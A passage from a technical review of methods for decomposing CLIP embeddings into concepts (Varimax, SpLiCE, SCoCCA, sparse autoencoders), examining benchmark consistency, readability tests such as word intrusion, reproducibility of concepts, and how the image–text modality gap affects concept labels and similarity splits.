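But directions of unequal strength can produce similar figures without any rotation. If the loadings are still normal noise but 50 of the 500 columns hold half of the total energy, the ten largest loadings of a typical image hold about 32% of its energy, almost the same as for Varimax, and the Hoyer index is 0.30. SVD directions have unequal strengths unless the singular values are equal, so unrotated SVD might score nearly as well. The rotation is meant to increase sparsity, but the benchmark doesn't include unrotated SVD, so we can't tell from the Varimax figures how much sparsity the rotation adds.

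SCoCCA's sparsity figures don't correct for differences in the lengths of its directions. A longer direction needs a smaller loading to make the same contribution. The benchmark's energy formula multiplies each squared loading by the squared length of its direction, but the direction has already been rescaled to length one, so the multiplication has no effect.

### Ten loadings per image

A person who wants a short description can keep the ten largest Varimax loadings and drop the rest. With orthogonal directions this is the best possible ten-loading code, as shown earlier, and the benchmark's averages give a rough idea of its fidelity. A cosine of 0.90 means that the full reconstruction keeps about 0.81 of the energy. The ten largest loadings hold 33% of that, so the cosine should be about

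√(0.33 × 0.81) = 0.52.

SpLiCE's reported cosine is 0.58. On ViT-B/32, the same calculation gives √0.51 = 0.71 for Varimax, where SpLiCE has 0.69.

These estimates come from averages, so individual images will differ, and the benchmark doesn't include the number of words behind SpLiCE's cosine. The ten largest weights hold 89% of the squared weights on ViT-L/14 and 79% on ViT-B/32, so most of a SpLiCE description is in its first ten words. On these figures, the two methods are about equally faithful at a length that people can read, and nearly all of Varimax's advantage comes from the other 490 loadings.

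The higher fidelity therefore helps someone who wants to edit an embedding and pass it to another program, since they can keep all 500 loadings. It is less useful to someone who reads only the top few loadings as a summary of the image, because those loadings leave out almost three-quarters of the embedding's energy.

### Figures that cannot all be right

Several figures in the benchmark are inconsistent. The relative error is at least one minus the squared cosine between the original and rebuilt vectors, whatever the length of the rebuilt vector. If every image had SpLiCE's average cosine of 0.58, the error would be at least 0.66, but the table lists 0.35.

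Variation between images doesn't resolve the contradiction. As long as no cosine is negative, the average error must be at least one minus the average cosine, which is 0.42 here. For TCAV, this more lenient limit is 0.50, but the reported error is 0.28. The reported errors for both methods are also below the limit on ViT-B/32.

The two columns may describe different vectors. For instance, Gordon and colleagues might have computed the cosine on centred embeddings and the error after adding the mean back, which makes the same absolute error smaller relative to the whole embedding. The SpLiCE figures would then be consistent if the mean held at least 47% of each embedding's energy, but the TCAV figures would require at least 63% on the same images. That is much more than the 30% implied by the MSCOCO similarities, although those come from a different CLIP model.

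SCoCCA's lead over Varimax is also suspect. By the Eckart-Young theorem, no other dictionary of 500 directions can have a smaller total squared error than Varimax on the embeddings Varimax was fitted to. Yet the table lists an error of 0.04 for SCoCCA and 0.15 for Varimax. The paper's text gives SCoCCA's error as 0.02, which widens the gap.

The theorem doesn't cover new images, and Gordon and colleagues score some measures on a test set without saying which images they used to compute the Varimax directions. But a difference between two sets of ordinary ImageNet photographs seems unlikely to produce a fourfold gap. The treatment of the mean could explain part of the gap. SCoCCA's algorithm ends by adding the mean back, while the description of Varimax stops at the centred embeddings. If the mean holds 30% of the energy, adding it back would lower Varimax's error from 0.15 to about 0.11,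 still well above 0.04.

The results for ViT-B/32 support the same conclusion. Truncated SVD with 500 of 512 directions omits at most 12/512 = 2.3% of the energy, and it omits that much only if all directions are equally strong. The reported Varimax error is 0.02, which is what we would expect if the twelve weakest directions were almost as strong as the average one. SCoCCA's error is 0.00 with the same number of directions.

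SpLiCE's sparsity figures don't seem to fit the vocabulary described in the supplement, which is the usual 15,000 terms plus the class names. Over about 15,500 loadings, a Hoyer index of 0.88 requires at least 250 nonzero ones. That minimum rises to about 1,500 if the top ten also hold 89% of the squared weights. A lasso in a 768-dimensional space generally needs no more than 768 nonzero loadings. With only 500 loadings in total, a code of 13 or more words would fit both figures. The index may have been computed over the 500 class names alone, which the paper also describes as its concept bank. If so, the benchmark may have tested a much smaller vocabulary than the one Bhalla and colleagues proposed.

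The finding that Varimax ranks above SpLiCE on full reconstruction is more reliable, because it holds on both models and agrees with Zhao and colleagues' curves. Testing SCoCCA's advantage over Varimax requires rerunning the comparison with the same centring and the same images, and with an unrotated SVD to check the errors.

### Sparse autoencoders on four models

Papadimitriou and colleagues avoided unequal budgets by counting the nonzero loadings per item for every method. They passed the COCO data set through CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2, four models that handle both images and text, and collected 600,000 embeddings. They trained several sparse autoencoders, which differ mainly in how they set loadings to zero. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest loadings for each item. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so a complicated picture can use more loadings than a plain one.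 JumpReLU removes any loading below a threshold.

With the same number of nonzero loadings, the autoencoders reconstructed the embeddings of all four models better than semi-non-negative matrix factorisation (Semi-NMF), which forbids negative loadings but allows negative entries in the directions. BatchTopK did slightly better than the other autoencoders.

The abstract presents this as an advantage over "other methods of linear feature learning", but the only other method in the comparison is Semi-NMF, with no SVD, ICA or Varimax. A rotated SVD with only its largest loadings kept would be easy to add and would show whether an overcomplete dictionary improves the fit at a given number of loadings.

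Their measure of fidelity, R², also differs from the ones above. It is one minus the ratio of the squared error to the variance around the mean, so reproducing only the mean scores zero. If the mean accounts for 30% of the energy, an R² of 0.8 corresponds to a relative error of 0.14, or a cosine of about 0.93 for a perpendicular projection. But in a collection of both images and captions, the modality gap counts as variance, so a direction that only separates images from text raises R² without describing the content of either.

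### The same methods on places instead of pictures

Fidelity also depends heavily on the model that made the embeddings. *What's in an Earth Embedding?* (Betti, Ricke and colleagues, 2026) applied one BatchTopK autoencoder design to three location encoders, which are networks that turn a latitude and longitude into a vector. The design allowed an average of 20 nonzero loadings per location, and its dictionary had only as many directions as the embedding has dimensions. The study trained on two sets of 100,000 locations, one spread evenly over land and the other drawn from places where people take photographs.

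For GeoCLIP, an encoder trained to match places with photographs, R² was 0.52 on the even set and 0.65 on the photographed places. With the same sparsity, R² for SatCLIP and Climplicit was at least 0.92 on the even set and 0.99 on the photographed places. A high R² might only mean that an encoder's embeddings vary along few directions, in which case 20 SVD directions could reconstruct them about as well. The reconstruction results don't include an SVD comparison to check this.

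Most of the concepts were not coherent, even though the reconstruction was accurate. Betti and colleagues measured how strongly sharing a concept correlates with looking alike in satellite images, across pairs of locations. For SatCLIP on the even set, this correlation averaged 0.13 over all concepts and reached 0.42 for the best one. Among the highest-scoring concepts for Climplicit, one picked out rainforest in the Amazon basin, but another responded to both farmland and desert around the Middle East and the Horn of Africa. Some responded to faults in the satellite images of Greenland. A good reconstruction should include these faults because they are regularities in the data, even though they don't describe the places themselves.

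They also applied SpLiCE with 2,000 common nouns from captions of satellite images. GeoCLIP already shares a space with a text encoder. For the other encoders, they had to train a text encoder to match the location embeddings, so the word directions were partly learned from the data. They call the resulting fidelity reasonable because the cosine is well above zero. In Bhalla and colleagues' experiments, random directions often matched real words on cosine, so random directions are a better baseline than zero here too.

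### When fidelity and usefulness part

In the SCoCCA benchmark, the two methods with the highest cosines also have the highest accuracies, but the cosine and accuracy rankings differ among the other methods. TCAV has the lowest cosine, 0.50, but classifies 62% of the images correctly, while K-means reaches only 53% with a cosine of 0.84. TCAV's directions come from classifiers trained on the class labels, so they keep little besides what separates the classes. NMF has a cosine of 0.74 and an accuracy of 12%, probably because its reconstructions stay close to the average image, which is similar to every photograph but doesn't help distinguish between them.

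Varimax on ViT-B/32 has a reported cosine of 1.00 after rounding, yet accuracy falls from 63% to 52%. Small reconstruction errors may be the cause, because two similar classes can have very close scores. Another possible cause is that the mean was not added back. For example, if an image scores 0.27 for "beagle" and 0.26 for "basset hound", and the average image scores 0.20 and 0.18, subtracting the mean leaves 0.07 and 0.08. The label then changes to "basset hound", even if the centred embedding is reconstructed perfectly. Anyone who uses the factorisation for classification should therefore add the mean back first.

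The number of classes also matters. Zhao and colleagues rebuilt ViT-B/32 embeddings from 50 concepts and classified them without removing any concept. Accuracy rose from 84.8% to 85.5% on Waterbirds and fell from 81.2% to 78.1% on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs that they sorted by hair colour. Both tasks have two classes, so only one direction in the embedding space affects the answer, and 50 concepts can easily cover most of it. On iWildCam, which has 182 animal classes, accuracy fell from 6.2% to 3.8%. Near-unchanged accuracy on a two-class task is therefore weak evidence that a factorisation preserves the rest of an embedding.

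SpLiCE's loss of accuracy also varies between studies, at 27 percentage points in the SCoCCA benchmark but at most nine on the four data sets that Bhalla and colleagues tested with 20 to 35 words. ImageNet's fine-grained classes may explain some of this difference. The penalty may too, but Gordon and colleagues don't report the value they used for SpLiCE.

Retrieval comes closer to testing the geometry of a collection, because it ranks many items against each other. Bhalla and colleagues used rebuilt embeddings to search sets of 1,024 MSCOCO images and captions. The word list beat random and learned dictionaries when the codes were very sparse, but with more than 30 concepts per image, a dictionary learned from images was slightly better at finding the right image for a caption. These searches compare images with texts, and similarities between images can behave differently.

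K-means is the clearest example. For unit vectors, an average cosine of 0.84 with the cluster centre means that the average similarity between two images in the same cluster is about 0.84² = 0.71. After reconstruction the images are identical, so their similarity becomes 1. A search for the photographs most like a given one would return its cluster in arbitrary order.

The full Varimax reconstruction should do much better. If the 19% of the energy it discards were spread evenly over the remaining 268 directions of ViT-L/14, the typical error in a similarity would be about 0.01. The error is no longer limited in this way when each image keeps only ten loadings, because different images then lose different directions.

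## How well people and automatic methods can read the concepts

A factorisation can rebuild embeddings accurately from directions that nobody can name, as unrotated SVD often does. To interpret a direction, analysts usually make a gallery of the few images with the highest loadings on it and look for what they have in common. Zhao and colleagues do this for each column of Z, and also label each direction with the texts whose embeddings project furthest along it.

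### Butterflies and screws

The paper's main example compares two Varimax concepts with two raw SVD directions, all computed from ViT-B/32 embeddings of the ImageNet validation images. Each has a gallery of nine images and four retrieved descriptions. The first Varimax gallery shows butterflies feeding, and all four descriptions mention butterflies feeding. The SVD gallery beside it mixes furniture with animals, and its descriptions range from a rain barrel to a monarch butterfly. The second Varimax gallery shows screws, while the matching SVD gallery mixes screws with knitwear.

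The descriptions of the screw concept are less convincing than its images. They mention two drumsticks, bassoon reeds, a pencil factory and a screwdriver set, which suggest "thin, straight objects" as much as "screws". The drumsticks also come first in the list for the raw SVD direction.

Zhao and colleagues picked the butterfly concept by hand to demonstrate the method and drew the screw concept at random from 50. One random draw is weak evidence about the other 49. Zhao and colleagues also don't explain how they chose the SVD direction to show beside each concept. This choice matters because the rotation mixes all the directions, so no SVD direction naturally corresponds to a given Varimax concept.

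An appendix shows 24 "top" ImageNet concepts and six from Waterbirds, so the butterfly example is probably not an exception. The Waterbirds concepts include particular kinds of bird, types of background and several birds together. But if "top" means strongest, these examples leave out the weaker concepts, which the recovery theorems give most reason to doubt.

The appendix also gives one example of arithmetic on concepts. Taking "group of dogs", subtracting "single dog" and adding "bird" gives a direction whose top images are groups of birds. Since the three directions are perpendicular, an image's score is its loading on the first, minus its loading on the second, plus its loading on the third. A group of birds can therefore outscore a single bird with the same "bird" loading only if the group loads more on "group of dogs" or less on "single dog". The "group of dogs" direction may partly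 represent groups in general, which its own gallery would not show. The appendix does not report how often such sums fail.

The September 2025 manuscript reports no test with human readers, and the abstract of Zhao and colleagues' 2026 journal version doesn't mention one.

### The images a gallery leaves out

A gallery of nine images shows a tiny part of a column with 50,000 loadings. Suppose 500 images have a loading of 0.5 on a concept and the other 49,500 have a loading of 0.05. The concept's energy, the sum of its squared loadings, is then 125 in the first group and about 124 in the second, so about half of it is in images with weak loadings. The nine images in the gallery account for less than 1%. A viewer can't tell from them whether a loading of 0.05 means a faint butterfly, a flower or nothing.

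In a study of a model that predicts protein structure, *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) checks the middle of the range by sampling from all of it. It divides each concept's activations into ten bands and sets six questions for every band that contains examples. Each question has four genuine examples and one intruder. A concept counts as readable if the judge finds the intruder at least half the time, compared with 20% by guessing.

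A gallery of the highest loadings also omits the negative end. In *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings with Automated Word Intruder Test*, Musil and Mareček (2022) grouped words by their strongest component. In about 361 components, most of these words were at one end, and in about 161 they were spread over both. These counts are averages over several runs, so they add up to slightly more than the 512 components. Musil and Mareček suspect that the spread-out components are mostly noise. The readable end can be the negative one, because ICA, like Zhao and colleagues' Algorithm 2, leaves the sign arbitrary.

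Sometimes both ends of a dimension have a meaning. In the rotated word vectors of Park and colleagues, one dimension has "depends", "depend" and "rely" at the positive end and "on", "upon" and "onto" at the negative end. These are words that tend to follow each other, not opposites. Someone who saw only the positive end would call the dimension "dependence" and misread every negative value on it.

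### Finding the odd one out

The word-intrusion test, which Chang and colleagues introduced for topic models in 2009, is more objective than a gallery because each question has a right answer. A person sees the top words of one dimension and one word from elsewhere, in random order, and has to pick the one that doesn't belong. In an example from Park and colleagues, "bigram" is easy to spot among "daughter", "wife", "sister", "mother" and "son". But the top words on one of their unrotated dimensions are "money", "toured", "season", "announced" and "banned", and a person could do little better than guess which word had been added to those.

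The intruder usually ranks in the bottom half of the tested dimension and the top 10% of another. The second condition makes it a strong example of something else, so people can't spot it just because it is an obscure word. The same test would work with photographs.

Word intrusion also makes it easy for researchers to avoid hand-picking the dimensions they test. Subramanian and colleagues, for example, drew 300 of their 1,000 dimensions at random and had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk do the test. *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017) argues that the test is expensive and that it classes each dimension as either readable or not, although readability is a matter of degree.

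### Replacing the judges with a formula

Park and colleagues had 16 sets of rotated vectors with 300 dimensions each, which they considered impractical to test on people. They calculated a distance ratio instead:

distance ratio = Σ_a D_inter(a) / Σ_a D_intra(a).

D_intra(a) is the average cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between the top five words of dimension a, and D_inter(a) is the average distance from those words to the intruder. A ratio of 1 means the intruder is, on average, as far from the top words as they are from each other.

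| Vectors | Distance ratio, skip-gram | Distance ratio, GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.26 | 1.10 |
| Sparse overcomplete (Faruqui and colleagues) | 1.09 | 1.05 |
| Varimax | 1.48 | 1.29 |
| Parsimax | 1.60 | 1.26 |
| Factor parsimony | 1.30 | 1.10 |
| Oblique Varimax | 1.40 | 1.22 |

Skip-gram is the method behind word2vec embeddings. Parsimax puts slightly more weight than Varimax on keeping each column simple, and factor parsimony puts all its weight there. Park and colleagues also displayed five randomly chosen dimensions before and after a parsimax rotation. The rotated dimensions include one with the words "paintings, portraits, painting, drawings, painter" and a purely grammatical one with "that, which, when, where, but".

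Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, object that replacing human judges with a distance measure largely invalidates the test, because the distance is directly related to how the top words were chosen. I agree with most of this. An orthogonal rotation changes only which five words head each list. The higher ratio shows that the rotated axes point towards tighter clusters of vectors. This is a real finding about geometry, but the test was meant to measure whether people see a theme in those clusters. The objection also applies to *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings* (2024), which scores ICA axes with a similar ratio.

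The distance ratio also gives different results from human tests on sparse vectors. In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015), Faruqui and colleagues gave intrusion questions to three people, whose agreement with one another rose from 57% on the original vectors to 71% on the sparse ones. But the distance ratio ranks vectors of this kind below the originals. If Park and colleagues measured distances between the sparse vectors themselves, this may be because words that share few nonzero coordinates are nearly perpendicular even when their meanings are related.

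Rotated dimensions are probably readable mainly at one end, which would fit Musil and Mareček's one-sided components. Park and colleagues conclude that both ends are somewhat readable, because Varimax's ratio is 1.48 at both the positive and negative ends. But the ratio rose to 2.00 when they used only the end with the larger values in each dimension. If intruders are about equally far from both ends, the other ends must have a ratio of about 1.17, which is worse than that of the unrotated vectors. The positive and negative averages are probably equal because the more readable end is positive in about half of the dimensions.

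A different formula can even favour the SVD. *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017) scores dimension k by

Σ_i Σ_j W_ik W_jk (W_i · W_j),

where W_i is the vector of word i. The score is high when words with large values on the dimension are similar to one another, which sounds like a fair definition of coherence. However, its total over all dimensions is the same after any orthogonal rotation. For a direction v of unit length the score equals vᵀ(WᵀW)²v, so the first SVD direction has the highest score of all, and each later one has the highest score among the directions perpendicular to those before it. By this measure, the best axes are the ones that Zhao and colleagues find hard to read.

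### People and language models on independent components

Musil and Mareček still used human judges. They trained 512-dimensional word2vec embeddings on a corpus of mostly news text and applied ICA. For each end of each component, they wrote a question with four top words and one intruder, 1,024 in all. Three people answered these questions for the original axes and the ICA axes. GPT-3.5 answered similar questions, with the four words drawn at random from the top 20. It also answered questions for the axes from principal component analysis (PCA), which is the SVD after subtracting the mean. Their 2024 version adds a smaller trial with GPT-4.

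| Judge | Intruders found, original axes | PCA axes | ICA axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (average of three) | 317 | – | 426 |
| GPT-3.5 | 292 | 274 | 467 |
| GPT-4 | 273 | – | 524 |

Guessing would find 205. If people either recognise a theme or guess, their scores imply that they recognised one at 27% of the ICA ends and 14% of the original ends. If each component has at most one readable end, roughly 54% of the ICA components and 27% of the original ones were readable. So ICA about doubled the number of readable components, but nearly half remained unreadable.

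For the original axes, all three people chose the correct intruder 90 times and the same wrong word 120 times. For ICA, they did so 190 and 82 times. People can evidently agree on a common theme in words that were not grouped by the dimension. Several colleagues who find a gallery convincing could be making the same mistake.

The GPT-3.5 figures come closest to a controlled version of the comparison between butterflies and furniture. ICA rescales and rotates the PCA axes. Rescaling doesn't change the order of the words on an axis, so the rotation accounts for the increase from 274 to 467. This supports the claim that rotation makes SVD directions more readable, although the evidence comes from words and ICA, not photographs and Varimax.

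The chance baseline is less clear for the language models than for people. GPT-3.5 tended to choose words at certain positions, so Musil and Mareček asked each question five times with the words in different orders and required at least three correct answers. A model that made a new random guess each time would pass only 6% of the questions, compared with 20% if each question were asked once.

A readable component can also be too narrow to be useful. One component collected the surnames of famous people called David. Other components combine well: in embeddings of fiction, multiplying a "sound" component by an "animals" component brought up "growl", "barking" and "purr". Combining components is a stronger check than reading each one alone, because the combined list has to make sense too.

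### Automatic judges for sparse autoencoders

Research on sparse autoencoders has mostly moved to automatic scoring. Usually, one language model writes an explanation of a concept from some examples, and another uses the explanation to predict which new examples will activate the concept. *C2R* (2026), which proposes a training method for autoencoders, scores 128 concepts per autoencoder this way, using 15 examples to write each explanation and 15 unseen ones to test it. Its judge, GPT-5-mini, matched human answers 97.3% of the time, with a correlation of 0.74. If both figures describe the same yes-or-no answers, the correlation is more informative, because only about one answer in twenty was "yes" and a judge that always answered "no" would match people about 94% of the time.

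*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) argues against requiring a written explanation, because generating one adds prompts and settings that can affect the score. The paper counts a concept as interpretable if a person can grasp it intuitively and so distinguish examples that activate it from examples that don't. This seems right for image concepts, since a texture or a camera angle may be easy to recognise but hard to describe.

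The scores may also be unreliable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of their variance to choices in the scoring pipeline. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) finds that such scores fail to separate trained models from random ones. A good score is therefore weak evidence without a control. For CLIP, the control could be a random rotation of the same k directions or an untrained encoder.

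No published study appears to have used a single test to compare the readability of Varimax, ICA and sparse-autoencoder concepts from the same CLIP embeddings. The closest recent work is *ICA Lens* (2026), which applies ICA to language models. It notes that ICA, unlike sparse autoencoders, has lacked stable fitting recipes, feature browsers and protocols for human annotation, and aims to provide a more complete workflow.

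### Whether the same concepts come back

Readability and repeatability need separate tests because concepts can have one without the other. For example, one run of an algorithm might return "butterflies" and "flowers", while a second run on the same images returns "insects" and "butterflies on flowers". All four concepts are readable, but the amount of "butterfly" measured in an image depends on the run. Conversely, the blended SVD axes described earlier can recur in every run without being readable.

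Li, Matsuda and Yanaka (2024), in *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA*, tested how consistently ICA finds the same components in 300-dimensional vectors for 50,000 words in each of three languages. They ran ICA ten times per language and grouped the resulting 3,000 components into 300 clusters by the size of their correlations. Each cluster's quality index is the average similarity inside it minus the average similarity to components outside it, and is close to 1 when a component recurs in every run. The index exceeded 0.8 for 118 clusters in English, 104 in Chinese and 64 in Japanese, so by this standard only 21% to 39% of the clusters were reliable.

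They then looked for matches between languages, using a statistical test on words with the same meaning. They took the best 118 clusters from each language, so at least 54 of the Japanese ones must have been below the 0.8 mark. Of these 354 clusters, 120 fell into 47 groups, and 26 of those groups covered all three languages, with themes such as fishing, religion and mathematics.

Five people who knew all three languages judged whether the matched axes were similar enough. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.364, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa measures how far the judges agree with each other, not how many matches they accept, so it does not by itself support Li and colleagues' conclusion that the axes agree fairly well with human judgement. The reported chance agreement of 0.531 implies that the judges gave one answer about 62% of the time and the other 38%, but neither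 figure shows which answer was "similar".

A harder requirement is that concepts recur in different models. Yamagiwa and colleagues applied ICA separately to five image models' embeddings of 100,000 ImageNet photographs. One of the models was trained, like CLIP, to align images with text. Once the axes were reordered to find the best matches, the ICA axes corresponded much more clearly between models than the PCA axes did. This makes it unlikely that such axes are accidents of a single network. However, all five sets of embeddings came from the same photographs, so a peculiarity of ImageNet could recur in all of them.

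It is still unclear whether more repeatable concepts are easier to read. The Boltz-1 study first compared its most and least repeatable concepts, matched on how often they were active, and found no difference in readability. But the matching left only very frequently active concepts, almost none of which were readable. A broader sample showed a correlation, partly because concepts for amino acids were both repeatable and readable by construction.

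Zhao and colleagues claim "robust, reproducible patterns" in their abstract, but they base this claim on their identification theorem. They repeated their noise test with five random seeds but don't report repeating the decomposition. One could test its reproducibility by splitting the images in half, factorising each half from several random starts, and matching the directions one to one. Papadimitriou and colleagues match autoencoder dictionaries one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. They found that heavily used concepts recur far more consistently than rare ones, which suggests reporting the result for each concept as well as the average.

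### Does sparse mean readable?

Much of this literature treats sparsity as a sign of interpretability. The best argument for this is the human test by Faruqui and colleagues, but their sparse vectors also had many more dimensions than the originals. Each dimension could therefore cover a narrower topic, which may explain the improvement as much as the zeros do. ICA also improved people's scores, without any penalty on nonzero loadings. Sparsity alone can't make a code interpretable, because assigning every image at random to one of 50 groups gives a perfectly sparse code with no meaning.

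The argument also conflates two kinds of sparsity. A concept's gallery is more likely to have a single theme if few images load strongly on the concept, while an image's description is short if the image has few strong loadings. Word intrusion tests only whether a gallery has a single theme. One could test the descriptions by giving people an image's ten largest loadings and asking them to pick the image from a set, but none of the studies above did so.

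Bhalla and colleagues avoid the naming problem by using words as the directions. Everyone can read "duck", "red" and "lake", but these words may misdescribe the embedding. The lasso picks words that add up to a nearby vector, so it may include a word that improves the sum but doesn't apply to the picture, or pick "sea" for one photograph and "beach" for an almost identical one. A learned direction fits the embeddings better, but its name may be too broad, too narrow or true only of the top nine images.

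Both kinds of error can be measured. *Word Equations* (2020), which builds word vectors from dimensions that are themselves words, ran the intrusion test with and without the dimension's name as a hint. For the dimension "ant", people had to find the intruder among "beetle", "insect", "devote", "bee" and "ants". An accurate name should help people find the intruder, and a misleading one should make them worse at it. The same design would work for SpLiCE's words and for labels on Varimax directions, using photographs drawn from the whole range of loadings.

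## Image and text embeddings on the same concepts

CLIP embeds images and texts in one space, so sentences also have loadings on directions learned from photographs. Zhao and colleagues use these text loadings to name their concepts. The loadings can also split the similarity between an image and a caption into contributions from individual concepts, which would help explain why CLIP scores one caption higher than another. Both uses assume that a direction represents the same concept in images and texts, and the modality gap is some reason to doubt this.

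### Naming image directions with text

Zhao and colleagues first learn the dictionary Y from image embeddings alone. They then stack the embeddings of M text descriptions as the rows of a matrix T and compute the text loadings

L = TY.

Each entry of L is the inner product of one description with one concept direction. For each concept, the paper's Algorithm 3 returns the descriptions with the largest entries in that concept's column.

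The descriptions come from earlier work on CLIP by Gandelsman and colleagues, who had ChatGPT describe the ImageNet classes. For other collections, Zhao and colleagues suggest generating descriptions with a language or vision-language model. They acknowledge that the labels depend on what the descriptions cover. Descriptions of object classes rarely mention blur, for example, so a direction for blurred photographs might get the name of an animal that people often photograph in motion.

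The algorithm also returns a description for every direction, even when none fits. In 512 dimensions, a random direction has a cosine of about 0.15 with the nearest of 3,000 random vectors, and the algorithm would still name the direction after that vector's description. Readers could judge the labels better if each came with its loading and the highest loading that a random direction gets.

The descriptions at the top of a column load more strongly on that concept than other descriptions do, but they may load even more strongly on a different concept. For example, "Close-up of bassoon reeds" is one of the labels for the screw concept, but it may load more strongly on a direction for musical instruments.

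### Splitting a similarity by concept

Let x be an image embedding and t a text embedding, with loadings z_j = x · y_j and ℓ_j = t · y_j on concept j. If the dictionary is orthogonal, the parts it leaves out, r_x and r_t, are perpendicular to every concept direction. The similarity is therefore exactly

x · t = Σ_j z_j ℓ_j + r_x · r_t.

Each concept contributes one product, and a remainder comes from outside the dictionary. The image of the dog on the beach from the first section has loadings of 0.48 on "dog" and 0.64 on "beach", and a leftover coordinate of 0.6. Suppose the corresponding values are 0.6, 0.64 and −0.48 for the caption "a dog on a beach", and 0, 0.8 and −0.6 for "an empty beach".

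| Caption | "Dog" product | "Beach" product | Remainder | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a dog on a beach" | 0.29 | 0.41 | −0.29 | 0.41 |
| "an empty beach" | 0 | 0.51 | −0.36 | 0.15 |

The right caption scores 0.26 higher than the other. "Dog" adds 0.29 to this difference, "beach" subtracts 0.10, and the remainder adds 0.07. These differences are more useful than the products themselves for explaining a choice between captions, because anything that contributes equally to both captions cancels out.

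The remainder can't exceed the product of the lengths of r_x and r_t. If a dictionary keeps 81% of an image's energy but only 30% of a caption's, that limit is √(0.19 × 0.70) = 0.36. In CLIP, even true pairs usually have cosines well below 0.5, so the remainder could be larger than the combined contribution of all the concepts. An explanation of a match by its top concepts should therefore include the remainder.

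The split is exact only if the directions are perpendicular in the space where CLIP compares images and texts, which the row and column scaling in Zhao and colleagues' algorithm doesn't guarantee. With overlapping directions, such as SpLiCE's words, one can still split the similarity using the image's weights alone. If the image is Σ_j w_j c_j + r, then

x · t = Σ_j w_j (c_j · t) + r · t.

But a word's contribution to the match then also includes its overlap with other words. For example, "sea" in the image's code adds to the match with a caption that mentions only a beach.

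### What the modality gap changes

In *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, Levi and Gilboa found that image and text embeddings lie on separate off-centre ellipsoid shells before CLIP scales them to length one. The shells differ in position and shape, and a flat boundary can separate them.

A difference in position adds a constant to the loadings. Write a text embedding as t = m_T + t′, where m_T is the average text embedding. Its loading on concept j is then

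ℓ_j = m_T · y_j + t′ · y_j.

The first term is the same for every text but differs between concepts. In the following example, the average text has loadings of 0.4 on "dog" and 0 on "beach".

| Text | Loadings without the average (dog, beach) | Loadings with it |
|---|---|---|
| "a puppy" | (0.2, −0.1) | (0.6, −0.1) |
| "waves" | (−0.1, 0.2) | (0.3, 0.2) |

"A puppy" has the higher "dog" loading in both columns, so the offset doesn't affect which description the algorithm chooses for "dog". But the offset makes "dog" the strongest concept in "waves". A constant offset therefore doesn't change Zhao and colleagues' labels, but it can change which concepts rank highest for a given sentence.

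Centring the text embeddings and then rescaling them to length one can change the labels, because each embedding is divided by its own length. Suppose the centred embeddings of two descriptions have loadings of 0.30 and 0.25 on a concept and lengths of 0.9 and 0.6. Rescaling changes the loadings to 0.33 and 0.42, which reverses their order.

A difference in shape can also reverse the order. If texts vary twice as much as images along "dog", all the "dog" loadings double and the ranking stays the same. If they instead vary twice as much along the direction halfway between "dog" and "beach", a text with true ("dog", "beach") loadings of (0.5, 0) appears as (0.75, 0.25), and one with (0.4, 0.4) appears as (0.8, 0.8). The second text now has the higher "dog" loading because the stretch has mixed some of its "beach" content into that loading, which subtracting the means can't correct.

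The offset also affects the similarities themselves. With x = m_I + x′, where m_I is the average image embedding,

x · t = m_I · m_T + x′ · m_T + m_I · t′ + x′ · t′.

When CLIP compares several texts with one image, the first two terms are the same for every text. The third is larger for texts that resemble the average image, regardless of what this image shows. Only the fourth depends on how the contents of the image and the text match. An analyst must include the third term to explain CLIP's choice, but should leave it out when describing the content that the image and text share. Zhao and colleagues' September 2025 manuscript doesn't discuss the gap.

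### Directions that only texts use

A dictionary learned from images keeps the directions along which images vary most, but texts may vary along others. Suppose lighting accounts for 80% of the variation in a collection of images and the presence of a dog for the other 20%, while the captions mention dogs but never lighting. A dictionary with one direction would contain only the lighting direction. The centred caption embeddings would have no loading on it, and the whole match between images and captions would be in the part of the embeddings that the dictionary leaves out.

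Text embeddings also seem to need many directions. In *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) measured this for 2,139 verbs and nouns from captions of everyday videos. They used Perception Encoder, which, like CLIP, embeds visual input and text in one space. They needed 79 directions to hold half of the energy of these word vectors and 343 to hold 90%. By the Eckart-Young theorem, no dictionary of 50 directions could hold half of their energy, even one fitted to these words. The result comes from a different model and a particular word list, but it is relevant to Zhao and colleagues because they use 50 directions in several experiments. They don't report the energy of each description's loadings, Σ_j ℓ_j², which they could use to measure the loss.

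Papadimitriou and colleagues studied sparse autoencoders trained on seven mixtures of image and text embeddings. The mixture strongly affected how many image and text concepts each autoencoder found, but the most heavily used concepts of both kinds were similar across mixtures. A dictionary learned mostly from images may therefore cover the main text concepts but miss many of the finer ones. Zhao and colleagues' dictionary is a more extreme case because it was learned without text and has far fewer directions.

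### Centring each side separately

The simplest remedy for the offset is to centre the images and the words separately, as SpLiCE does. This removes every term of the similarity except x′ · t′, but it doesn't change the shapes of the two groups.

A weighted sum of enough words can fully reconstruct any image embedding, as shown earlier, contrary to Peirone and colleagues' argument that these differences in shape prevent it. The differences do make short descriptions less accurate. If images vary along directions where words vary little, reproducing that variation takes many words, or large weights that partly cancel.

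### Canonical correlation analysis

Gordon and colleagues start SCoCCA with canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which Harold Hotelling introduced in 1936. It looks for pairs of directions, one for images and one for texts, along which matching items have the most strongly correlated scores. The procedure for n matched pairs is:

1. Subtract the average image embedding from the images and the average text embedding from the texts.
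2. Compute the covariance matrices Σ_I for images and Σ_T for texts, and the cross-covariance Σ_IT between them.
3. Whiten both sides, which gives M = Σ_I^(−1/2) Σ_IT Σ_T^(−1/2).
4. Compute the SVD M = Q_I S Q_Tᵀ and keep the k strongest directions. The entries of S are the correlations between the paired scores.
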